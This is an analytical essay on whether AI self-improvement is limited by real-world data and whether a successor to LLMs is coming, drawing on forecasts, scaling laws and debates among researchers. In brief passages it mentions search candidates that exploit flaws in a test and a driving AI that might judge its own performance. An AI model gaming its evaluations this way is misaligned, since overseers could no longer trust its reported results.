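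It seems right that no AI could come out of a data centre already knowing exactly what a neighbourhood will buy, but a person opening her first bakery doesn't know either. She guesses the demand for walnut rye from the price of other bread, bakes twenty loaves and sees how many are left at closing time. The argument doesn't show that an AI would need more days of sales than she does to find out.

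Reed's own example has the same gap. He spends weeks planning for Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours, and his plan is useless after roughly five minutes. This is a good reason to distrust preparation, but a forecaster would also want to know how much a very good learner would improve by the second game, and the example doesn't include that.

A harder problem is that the tasks themselves may change as AI spreads, a point Reed credits in a footnote to the AI policy researcher Herbie Bradley. If every bakery in town lets an agent set its prices, rivals and customers will adapt, and last year's records will be misleading. A system could keep up only by continuing to learn from the economy.

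### Judging progress from inside

Goodhart's law is relevant because researchers need a test to tell which algorithm is better. Reed asks how a future Claude 8 could know that its latest idea had made Claude 9 better at becoming president if it could see only the score on a become-president test.

A small calculation shows how much this matters. Say that researchers have 1,000 candidate algorithms. Each has a score in simulation, $s$, and a real usefulness, $r$, both measured in standard deviations from the average. If both follow a bell curve and their correlation is $\rho$, then the usefulness we should expect from a candidate with score $s$ is

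$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid s] = \rho s$$

The best of 1,000 candidates will score about 3.2 in simulation, but if $\rho$ is 0.3, we should expect it to be only about 1.0 above average in reality. With a million candidates, the best simulated score rises to about 4.9 and the expected real gain to about 1.5. The gap between the simulated and real gains therefore grows as researchers search through more candidates. In practice the gap could be even larger, because an extensive search also finds candidates that exploit flaws in the test.

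Suppose the researchers take the ten best of the original 1,000, try each one properly in real shops and keep the best performer, which has an expected usefulness of about 2.3. The ten real trials raise expected usefulness more than 999,000 extra simulated ones would. Reed is right that the researchers need a signal from outside, but on these assumptions they don't need a very large one, and they could run the ten trials at the same time.

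### Do learning algorithms carry over?

Reed makes a similar argument about continual learning. Suppose automated researchers wanted to perfect an algorithm that leaves the data centre knowing little about the world and then learns everything quickly. Reed argues that they would need a diverse set of real problems, which evolution had, to compare the candidates. In the calculation above, this would mean that $\rho$ is low.

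A commenter under the essay found this unlikely because it would require many algorithms that learn equally well in every simulated environment anyone can build, yet differ greatly in how well they learn in the real world. Another reader replied that simulations are still very far from the real world, especially beyond the frontier of science.

Davidson distinguishes a trained network from the algorithm that trained it. AlphaZero had to learn chess and Go separately, but it used the same algorithm for both. Engineers designed the transformer for text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. The human learning algorithm evolved on the savannah, and people now use it to learn string theory. Davidson adds that AI companies could deliberately seek algorithms that work in new domains, which evolution never did. They could develop an algorithm on coding and mathematics, test it on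 World of Warcraft or a government's outdated computer system, and try again if it did badly.

These examples are impressive, but they are famous because they transferred. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a 2026 essay, describes a long period when every other thesis in the field seemed to propose a replacement for Adam, a standard version of gradient descent. Each one beat Adam on some narrow test, but Adam is still widely used.

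Experiments in which computers search for new learning rules provide a fairer sample. At Google DeepMind, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) used a second network to determine how an RL agent learns from its experience. Many agents played different games at once, and the training program adjusted the second network to improve the agents' performance. A rule discovered on 57 Atari games also worked well in unfamiliar games with very different images and controls. The rules improved as the training games became more numerous, diverse and complex. Davidson can cite the transfer to unfamiliar games, and Reed can cite the need for diverse training, though the training problems were all video games.

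In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) discovered a learning rule by training agents on sixteen artificial games instead of human-designed ones. Random neural networks generated the games, each with its own dynamics and rewards. Gaspard then used the rule to train new agents on six human-designed games. On all six, it did better than the untrained rule but worse than DQN, a standard algorithm. In a game about landing a spacecraft, the average score rose from −185 to 47, while DQN reached 188. DeepMind's rule, which was discovered using 103 human-designed games, beat Gaspard's on five of the six. Gaspard's rule may have done worse because the artificial games were too similar, or because the training was too short, since Gaspard used only eight graphics cards.

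Agents that write new algorithms as code also have trouble with unfamiliar problems. In *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026) had agents develop algorithms on one set of problems, and those algorithms often did worse on a hidden set. The agents did better when the researchers tuned their instructions over a wider range of tasks, even in areas of machine learning that the tuning had left out. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning algorithms often transfer poorly to new environments.

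So Davidson's claim that learning algorithms generalise very well is too strong to be a general rule. But variety was what helped in these experiments, and nothing in them suggests that it has to come from the economy.

### From simulation to the real world

Research on robots mostly tests whether a *skill* carries over from simulation to the real world, which is harder than what Davidson needs. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand, only in simulation, to solve a Rubik's Cube. The training program randomly varied the cube's size, the friction and other details. This approach can work even if the simulator is inaccurate, as long as the range of variations includes real conditions. The real hand then succeeded about 60% of the time with a moderately scrambled cube and 20% with the hardest scrambles.

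Driving is harder to simulate because it involves other people. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the driverless-taxi company Waymo explains that replaying recorded traffic isn't enough, because the recorded cars don't react to what the AI does. It therefore drives tens of billions of miles in simulations where the surrounding traffic does react, which lets it rehearse rare events, such as a car suddenly cutting across three lanes of a freeway. A separate AI critic looks for bad driving both in simulation and on the road, because the driving AI might otherwise end up judging its own performance. Waymo can do all this partly because it can check the simulator against more than 300 million miles of real driving, a total reported as of late October in 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026).

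Sceptics see self-driving cars as a warning. Transformer cites a case study by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in which self-driving cars developed much as AlphaZero did but took decades instead of hours, because safety limits how quickly developers can test each new version. The same limit would apply to surgery, but much less to a bakery, where a bad experiment wastes some flour and drives away a few customers.

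Deploying robots may not produce the data that Reed has in mind, either. *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?*, a 2026 essay by a sceptic, argues that most working robots need large support teams, so companies can't deploy many of them, and that their data are less valuable than people assume. Self-driving is the main exception. If that is right, real-world practice accumulates slowly even for companies that are trying to get it.

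### How much practice a learner needs

People need far less practice than today's AI. Patel collects some comparisons in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), and the table adds others from *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*.

| Skill | A person | An AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Language | About 200 million words by adulthood | Tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens for a leading LLM |
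| Driving | About 20 hours of practice | 10 billion miles by Tesla's customers with its driving software on |
| The video game StarCraft II | Well under a year to become competitive | 18 years of human games, then 13,300 years of play against itself, for DeepMind's AlphaStar |
| Atari games | 2 hours for the human baseline | 2 hours for EfficientZero V2, which beat the human score in 15 of 26 games |

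The driving figures overstate the gap because they leave out the sixteen years a teenager has already spent learning how objects move. Patel allows for this and still finds a gap of three to four orders of magnitude. A sixteen-year-old has been awake for about 93,000 hours. Driving Tesla's 10 billion miles at 30 miles per hour would take about 330 million hours, or some 3,600 times as long. Waymo's 300 million miles would take only about 100 times as long as the teenager's waking hours. The companies may not train on every mile, so these ratios are rough.

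*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* attributes most of the difference to such head starts and to practical limits, such as the small computer in a car. It describes a 2018 experiment in which Dubey and colleagues redrew a simple platform game so that its ladders, keys and monsters were no longer recognizable. People took under two minutes to finish the original game and more than twenty to finish the redrawn one. EfficientZero V2 instead learns quickly by building a world model, which it uses to plan and to learn more from each real step.

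Byrnes replied under the essay that the head start doesn't explain everything. No known algorithm could spend the equivalent of eighteen years in virtual worlds, videos and books, and then learn to drive from thirty hours in a car. Byrnes argued that if one existed, somebody would have used it, because that would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did. The essay's author agreed that a few ideas were missing, but gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied real driving.

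The learner Byrnes imagines gets mostly digital experience, which matters for Reed's argument. If such an algorithm is possible, the shortage of practice data for each job becomes much less serious, because the learner can get general experience where data are plentiful.

A larger LLM alone probably wouldn't get there. DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" paper fitted the loss of a model with $N$ weights, trained on $D$ tokens, with the formula

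$$L = c + \frac{A}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{B}{D^{0.28}}$$

When a developer divides a fixed amount of computing optimally between model size and data, the weights term is about 0.82 times as large as the data term. An infinitely large model would have no weights term, so it could reach the same loss with a data term 1.82 times as large, which requires $1.82^{1/0.28} \approx 8.5$ times less data. Patel rounds this to ten. The gap in the language row is at least 50,000. However, the formula describes training from scratch on text. An LLM given the manual for an unfamiliar program in its context window can often use the program straight away, so the gap is much smaller for some kinds of learning.

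### Collecting what is missing

Davidson distinguishes three kinds of data shortage. In the bakery they might look like this:

- **Quantity:** the developer has a year of sales records from one shop and needs a thousand more like it.
- **Quality:** the developer has plenty of records, but they come from mediocre bakeries.
- **Coverage:** the records list what each shop sold, and say nothing about how the baker decided what to bake.

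He expects coverage to be the main problem once AI has automated its own research, since the resulting system will have been trained for research and not for most other jobs. But he thinks companies could fix this quickly. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, an AI could learn from more than 300 years of experience. To learn a skill that only one person in a firm has, the AI would have to follow that person around like an apprentice.

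Three hundred years of experience collected in four months is less varied than it sounds, because recordings from May to August would include no Christmas rush and no shop that slowly lost its customers over three years. They would also show only what human bakers tried. Reed thinks an AI company may well build factories and fit the workers with cameras and motion sensors in a similar scheme, but that this would take time and a lot of money. He told Transformer that even if everyone at the chipmaker TSMC recorded and narrated their work, developers would first need months of recordings, and their first attempt at using them would fail.

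Firms may also refuse to share their data because a competitor could use the AI that learned from it. Davidson thinks AI companies could pay enough to overcome this, but he describes a case in which payment fails because no deal would hold, even though every firm could gain from one. Three firms in the sandwich business earn $1 a year each. If all three sell their data to an AI company, the industry's profits rise to $9. If only two sell, profits rise to $5, but the third firm then owns the only scarce input and can take $4 of that. The two sellers are left with $1 between them, down from $2. If all three sell, at least one gets $3 or less and would have earned more by holding out.

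A simpler solution is an exclusive contract, under which an AI trained on a firm's data works only for that firm. Learning would be slower because nobody would pool the data. Even so, Davidson guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to automate most work within a year of the period of rapid self-improvement he expects. Reed expects the delays to add up and make the whole process several years longer than the optimists think. AI companies can also collect task data without waiting for customers to adopt their products. A commenter on Reed's essay pointed out that they seem to get more of it by hiring experts than from deployment.

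### The paradigm tax

Automated AI researchers would probably be worse at working with a new kind of AI than with the current kind. Today's LLMs are trained on millions of posts, tutorials and programs that people have written about transformers. If an AI invented a replacement, no such material would exist. Davidson calls the resulting loss of ability the "paradigm tax". An AI that matched human researchers on today's methods might fall behind them on the methods it had just invented. It could write its own tutorials, but a learner that needs thousands of examples gets little from a few papers. This is similar to Reed's argument, because a new technique in AI research is another task without a record.

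Davidson thinks the tax would slow progress without stopping it from speeding up. Suppose that, with no tax, AI takes 12 months to make one step of progress, 8 months to make the next and 5.3 the one after, with each step two-thirds as long as the last. However many steps there are, the total never exceeds

$$12 + 8 + 5.3 + \dots = \frac{12}{1-\tfrac{2}{3}} = 36 \text{ months}$$

If the tax makes every step 50% longer, the steps take 18, 12, 8 months and so on, for a total of 54 months. Progress arrives later, but it still accelerates because each step is shorter than the one before.

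This assumes that the slowdown lengthens every step by the same proportion. Davidson argues that each new paradigm arrives without a body of human writing about it, so the third should be no worse off than the first. But the difficulty might compound, because each paradigm builds on an earlier one that the AI only partly understands. If the steps took 1.5, 2.25 and 3.375 times as long as they otherwise would, each would last exactly 18 months and progress wouldn't accelerate.

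A fixed delay would also change the result. If every step needs six months of real-world trials, the steps take 18, 14 and 11.3 months, and no later step can take less than six. Reed's emphasis on slow, sequential interaction with the world fits a fixed delay better than a percentage. The calculation also assumes that the steps would get shorter without any tax. One reader of Davidson's essay doubted that they would until AI learned about as efficiently as people, because good research judgement has to keep up with a changing field.

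Davidson is less confident about the period before AI can do its own research. He accepts that a lack of data might prolong it significantly, since there is plenty of code to learn from but few records of how good researchers choose what to try. He would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the period that follows.

### Between the two positions

The reader who called Reed's essay an accurate model of LLMs took a position between Reed and Davidson, accepting that LLMs will probably need a lot of real-world data but leaving open whether other paradigms will. A company might be able to test a new continual learning algorithm well enough with a couple of hundred robots roaming behind a data centre for a year. Unlike evolution, researchers also have a working example of an efficient learner in the human brain, which could help if anyone can reverse-engineer even part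 of it.

Two hundred robots running for a year would gather as much experience as ten people do in their first twenty years. If two years of experience were enough to identify a good algorithm, the company could compare a hundred designs, far more than the ten real trials in the calculation about Goodhart's law. This would be a strong test of how well an algorithm learns to move around and handle objects, but a weaker test of how well it learns to bargain with a supplier or keep a customer, because the robots would have nobody to practise on. AI companies could test those abilities through their products, which already reach more than a billion people, but Reed could fairly call that deployment.

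## How long LLMs are likely to remain the right model

It may be possible to estimate how long a new paradigm takes to arrive, even though nobody can say which rival to LLMs will work. Scott Alexander tries to do this in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He is arguing against people who say we needn't worry about AGI for a long time because it needs a new paradigm.

### Guessing from a paradigm's age

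Alexander relies on Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably go on lasting. The usual derivation assumes that today is a random moment in the paradigm's life. If the paradigm has lasted $T$ years and has $R$ years left, the share of its life already past is $T/(T+R)$, and at a random moment that share is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The next paradigm arrives within $t$ years if the share is at least $T/(T+t)$, so

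$$P(R \le t) = 1-\frac{T}{T+t} = \frac{t}{T+t}$$

The chance is 25% when $t = T/3$ and 50% when $t = T$. Transformers date from 2017, so $T$ is 9, and the rule gives a 25% chance of an equally big advance within three years. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, so $T$ is 16, and the chance of an equally big advance is 25% within five years and four months, which he rounds to five years. On these figures, even someone who thinks AGI needs an idea as big as deep learning should see a 25% chance of that idea arriving by about 2031.

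But the rule also gives a 25% chance that nothing as important as the transformer arrives for another 27 years. Alexander has good reason to stress the early dates, since his opponents ignore them, but the late ones are just as likely.

The answer also depends heavily on when the clock starts.

| Starting point | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning (2024) | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years |
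| Transformer (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years |
| Deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years |
| Backpropagation (1986) | 40 years | 13 years | 40 years |
| Multi-layer networks (1967) | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years |

Backpropagation computes how much each weight in a deep network contributed to an error. Researchers popularised it in 1986 and LLMs still depend on it, but it isn't on Alexander's list, which has nothing between 1967 and 2010. Byrnes expects a very different learning algorithm, so 1986 may be a fairer starting point for his view than 2017. Starting from 1986 would move the 25% date from 2029 to 2039.

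We can also test the rule on the past. Someone applying it in 2009, and counting from 1967, would have given deep learning about a 2% chance of arriving within a year. One surprise doesn't refute a rule about probabilities, but it does show how much the rule leaves out, such as faster chips, new data and other developments a researcher in 2009 could have seen coming.

### More researchers, and the right idea

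The field has grown enormously since 2017, so it might be better to measure time by the amount of research done than by calendar years. If the number of researchers grows by 20% a year, they will do about a third as much work in the next 16 months as in the past nine years. This gives a 25% chance of an advance like the transformer within 16 months, instead of within three years. For an advance like deep learning, the same chance is reached in about 18 months, so the choice between the two starting dates hardly matters.

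On the other hand, researchers tend to find the easy ideas first. Alexander thinks the two effects usually cancel out, so he is content to count in calendar years. He regards the rule as an upper limit on the wait because he expects AI to speed up research soon. That seems too confident, since most of the new researchers are improving LLMs. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of the published model designs and datasets of 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The gain from designs is modest for six years of work by a fast-growing field, though the companies' secret designs may have done better.

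A big advance also might not be the one AGI needs. If one in three advances of this size were the one needed, the 25% chance within three years would fall to about 8%. It would fall further if AGI needed several new ideas, such as one for learning on the job and another for learning from few examples.

A replacement for LLMs could arrive sooner. The key idea may already be published without its importance being clear, just as nobody in 2017 could be sure how much the transformer would matter. Alexander also expects a shorter delay between invention and use than the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT. He says companies spent most of that time scaling up, and they now have the computers. A shorter delay fits Byrnes's view that a brain-like system would need little computing, but it is less likely if the new system needs practice data that nobody has collected.

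### Extrapolating through a change of paradigm

Alexander's other claim, that progress will resume from wherever LLMs get stuck, doesn't depend on dates. He expects companies to stay with LLMs as long as more computing keeps improving them. If that stops, he predicts "a few months of confusion" while they try the alternatives they already know about.

Suppose that LLMs score 100 on some index of ability in 2026, gain 10 points a year, and stop improving at 120 in 2028. Extending the earlier trend gives a forecast of 160 for 2032. If a replacement takes over at 120 after six months and gains 10 points a year, it will reach 155 by 2032, and the forecast will be nearly right. But if the best alternative is only at 60 in 2028 and gains 20 points a year, companies will have no reason to switch until 2031, and the score in 2032 will be 140. In Byrnes's scenario, the alternative might be at 20 in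 2030, when hardly anyone is paying attention, and at 300 two years later.

Alexander's "few months" therefore assumes that an alternative close to the level of LLMs already exists. No non-LLM candidate with published results is close to LLMs at general intellectual work.

One Astral Codex Ten reader gave a reason to expect a successor to LLMs to arrive late and suddenly. An assistant that learns on the job is no use to an employer if it needs 500 to 1,000 demonstrations where a person needs five or ten. Such a system could become ten times as efficient and still attract no customers, then become useful quite quickly. Other readers disputed whether companies are waiting for LLM progress to stall before they look for alternatives, and the new companies founded by former LLM researchers suggest that some people aren't. One reader pointed out that a model that learns on the job is less attractive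 when a better model comes out every couple of months, because customers would have to start over after each upgrade. Rapid progress in LLMs may therefore delay their replacement.

Byrnes's argument against extrapolation in *Foom & Doom 1* relies on the comparison of LSTMs and transformers in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). The chart he cites plots loss against the number of weights, though he describes its curves as performance against compute. In the chart, LSTMs predict the early tokens of a text as well as transformers do but fall behind on later ones.

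*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) compares how much computing an LSTM and a modern transformer need to reach the same loss. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. At the scale of the largest training runs of 2017, the estimated gap was about 77 times. The gap grows with scale if the loss above some unavoidable minimum is $aC^{-\alpha}$, where $C$ is the computing used, and the transformer has a larger $\alpha$ than the LSTM.

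This supports Byrnes's narrow claim that a curve is specific to an algorithm, but it is a rather unhelpful example of what he expects. The transformer's advantage was modest at small scale and grew as companies spent more, so it could affect the trend gradually. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the switch from LSTMs to transformers made training 352 times as efficient by 2023, and that all the gains they could account for made it 3,360 times as efficient. (They tested models of at most 29 million weights, so the larger figures are extrapolations.) A very large change can therefore leave the yearly trend looking smooth.

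Byrnes instead expects an algorithm that does far more with far less computing. In a note added to his essay in July 2026, he argues that LLMs have had a long run of efficiency gains because they depend on data and computing, and that brain-like AGI would not follow this pattern. If he is right, the history of transformers is a poor guide to the next paradigm, but so is every other paradigm change since 2010.

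### Is LLM progress stalling?

On the evidence of November 2026, LLMs are nowhere near a limit that would make companies look for another approach. That month OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. This loss is the quantity $L$ introduced at the beginning, calculated here on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the models had not trained on. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist argues that progress in prediction is key to understanding the rest of AI's progress.

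According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76. A loss of $L$ means that a model typically gives the correct token a probability of $e^{-L}$, which is about 37%, 40% and 47% for these three models. OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70.

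In the METR post *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the loss figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. Under standard scaling laws, the decline should slow, because each further reduction should take more computing than the last. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate but takes less than five months at the new one.

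The acceleration may not last. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a more mundane explanation, that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved its problems. The gains from two years of ordinary research would then have appeared all at once, followed by a few larger training runs on existing computers. If so, the steep rise is a one-time jump, and progress should slow in 2027.

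Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the 2026 bend is a measurement artefact. OpenAI concedes that its sample of code is small. It also changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but it did so in 2024, which wouldn't explain a bend two years later. A more basic limit is that the sample is code, where LLMs come closest to training on the work itself, so better prediction of it is little evidence of whether models are getting better at other work, such as running a bakery.

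Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the figures as support for his existing view that pretraining never stalled and merely became boring. The earlier part of the curve fits that view less well. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

The models nevertheless improved greatly in those years. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from RL, whose effects pretraining loss does not measure.

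This is the best recent test of Alexander's claim about extrapolation. One source of progress slowed, another took over, and the overall trend sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three of four measures from about the time reasoning models appeared. The exception was a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent RL has not focused on. nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024 onwards), points out that OpenAI's pace doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025, and suspects that both companies got the same gain from RL at different times. If so, the two doublings are not a reason to expect more.

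Progress continued after 2023, but not at the rate that extending the trend would have predicted. However, RL had an advantage that a new paradigm might not have, because it started from pretrained networks that could already write, calculate and program. A system that starts from random weights would have to learn these skills to reach the level of LLMs.

Policy may also slow progress. Pachocki has proposed that companies agree not to go below certain losses until they can monitor their models better. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published the company's own loss curve, also falling over time, and warned that a limit on loss would have drawbacks. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that when loss is held fixed, open models still improve about half as fast as the best open models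 overall. If that applies to the leading companies, a cap on loss could slow progress by half at most.

### Would LLMs find their own replacement?

If LLMs discovered the next paradigm, LLM trends would help predict when it arrives, even if they didn't help predict what it would be like. OpenAI says it could conceivably see an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the one in mathematics, as soon as 2027. Byrnes expects LLMs to be no more than a research tool in the search for the next paradigm, but he isn't sure he cares who makes the discovery, because he is worried about the world after it.

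Google DeepMind's safety report for a new model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found in October "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research. AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved.

On November 29 Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that AI's help in building its successors had been a major factor in the recent Gemini models. According to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026), that help includes designing networks, tuning settings, generating training data and finding bugs. *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that agents now control part of the computing used to develop future versions.

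Both accounts may be true. A tool can do much of the work without making the whole process much faster if it doesn't do the slow parts. The report deserves more weight because it set out to measure the effect on the whole process, whereas Kavukcuoglu gave a general impression while describing his company's success. Most of the tasks on Faisal's list improve the existing recipe, and none of this evidence shows an AI choosing to abandon it.

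That choice requires research judgement, which Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tried to measure in *TASTE*. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety research and asked experienced researchers to score each one from 1 to 5. The researchers discussed their disagreements and could then revise their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals on which people were confident and tended to agree. They estimate that a human researcher picks the preferred proposal in 77% of pairs. Claude Fable 5 picked it in 60%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

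The gap is larger than it looks. If a judge's ratings and the true quality of proposals both follow a bell curve with correlation $\rho$, the judge will order a random pair correctly with probability

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$$

The model's accuracy of 60% then means a correlation of about 0.31, and the person's 77% means about 0.75. If each picks a favourite from 1,000 proposals, the model's choice will be about 1.0 standard deviations better than average and the person's about 2.4. Both correlations are likely to be too high, because this calculation treats the researchers' preferences as the truth and pairs that people agree on are probably easier than most.

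The test also has only 92 pairs, so a model that guesses will often score five points above or below 50%. A score of 60% is therefore fairly good evidence that the model did better than guessing, but it leaves a lot of doubt about how much better.

Even a larger version of TASTE might be of little use in predicting who will find a new paradigm. It covers safety research and keeps only the pairs on which people agreed, so it leaves out the strange proposals that people disagree about, where one might expect to find a new paradigm. A laboratory could also manage with poor judgement if it could test every idea. Learning algorithms are relatively easy to test, because researchers can run them and see how well they learn.

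Small-scale tests can miss the best ideas. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a method that improves efficiency by only 1.1 times in a small training run but 4 times in one 100,000 times as large. An AI that tried thousands of ideas at small scale might well discard it. Davidson thinks such methods would reduce the speed-up from automated research only slightly, because companies probably compare each year's algorithms at similar scales. But his calculation covers the steady improvement of existing methods, and a search for a new paradigm has no earlier curve to compare with. Any new paradigm the AI found would also be subject to the paradigm tax.

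Given what LLMs have done in mathematics, they seem likely to contribute a good deal to the search, but people will probably still decide which strange ideas deserve a large training run, at least for the next year or two.

### What experts expect

In early 2025, at least, most researchers apparently didn't expect the methods of the time to be enough for AGI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published a survey that March in which 76% of 475 respondents, most of them academics, said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

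The result is hard to interpret now. The wording leaves unclear whether using much more RL counts as scaling up or as a new approach, and a respondent who thought LLMs needed only a better memory could have given the same answer as one who agreed with Byrnes. The survey also came before AI had solved any famous open problem in mathematics. The survey would be worth repeating with the LLM recipe defined explicitly.

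Forecast dates also depend on how the question is worded. Suppose a survey asked when AI will outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The word "every" would make this a demanding test, since a single occupation where AI lags would be enough to delay the date.

A predicted date for AGI also doesn't show which paradigm would produce it, but the duration rule gives a rough idea of how likely a major new advance is by then. Under that rule, the chance of another advance as big as the transformer is 31% by 2030 and 73% by 2050. For one as big as deep learning, the chance is 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2050. People therefore have fairly good reason to picture AGI as an improved LLM if they expect it around 2030, but much less if they expect it around 2050.
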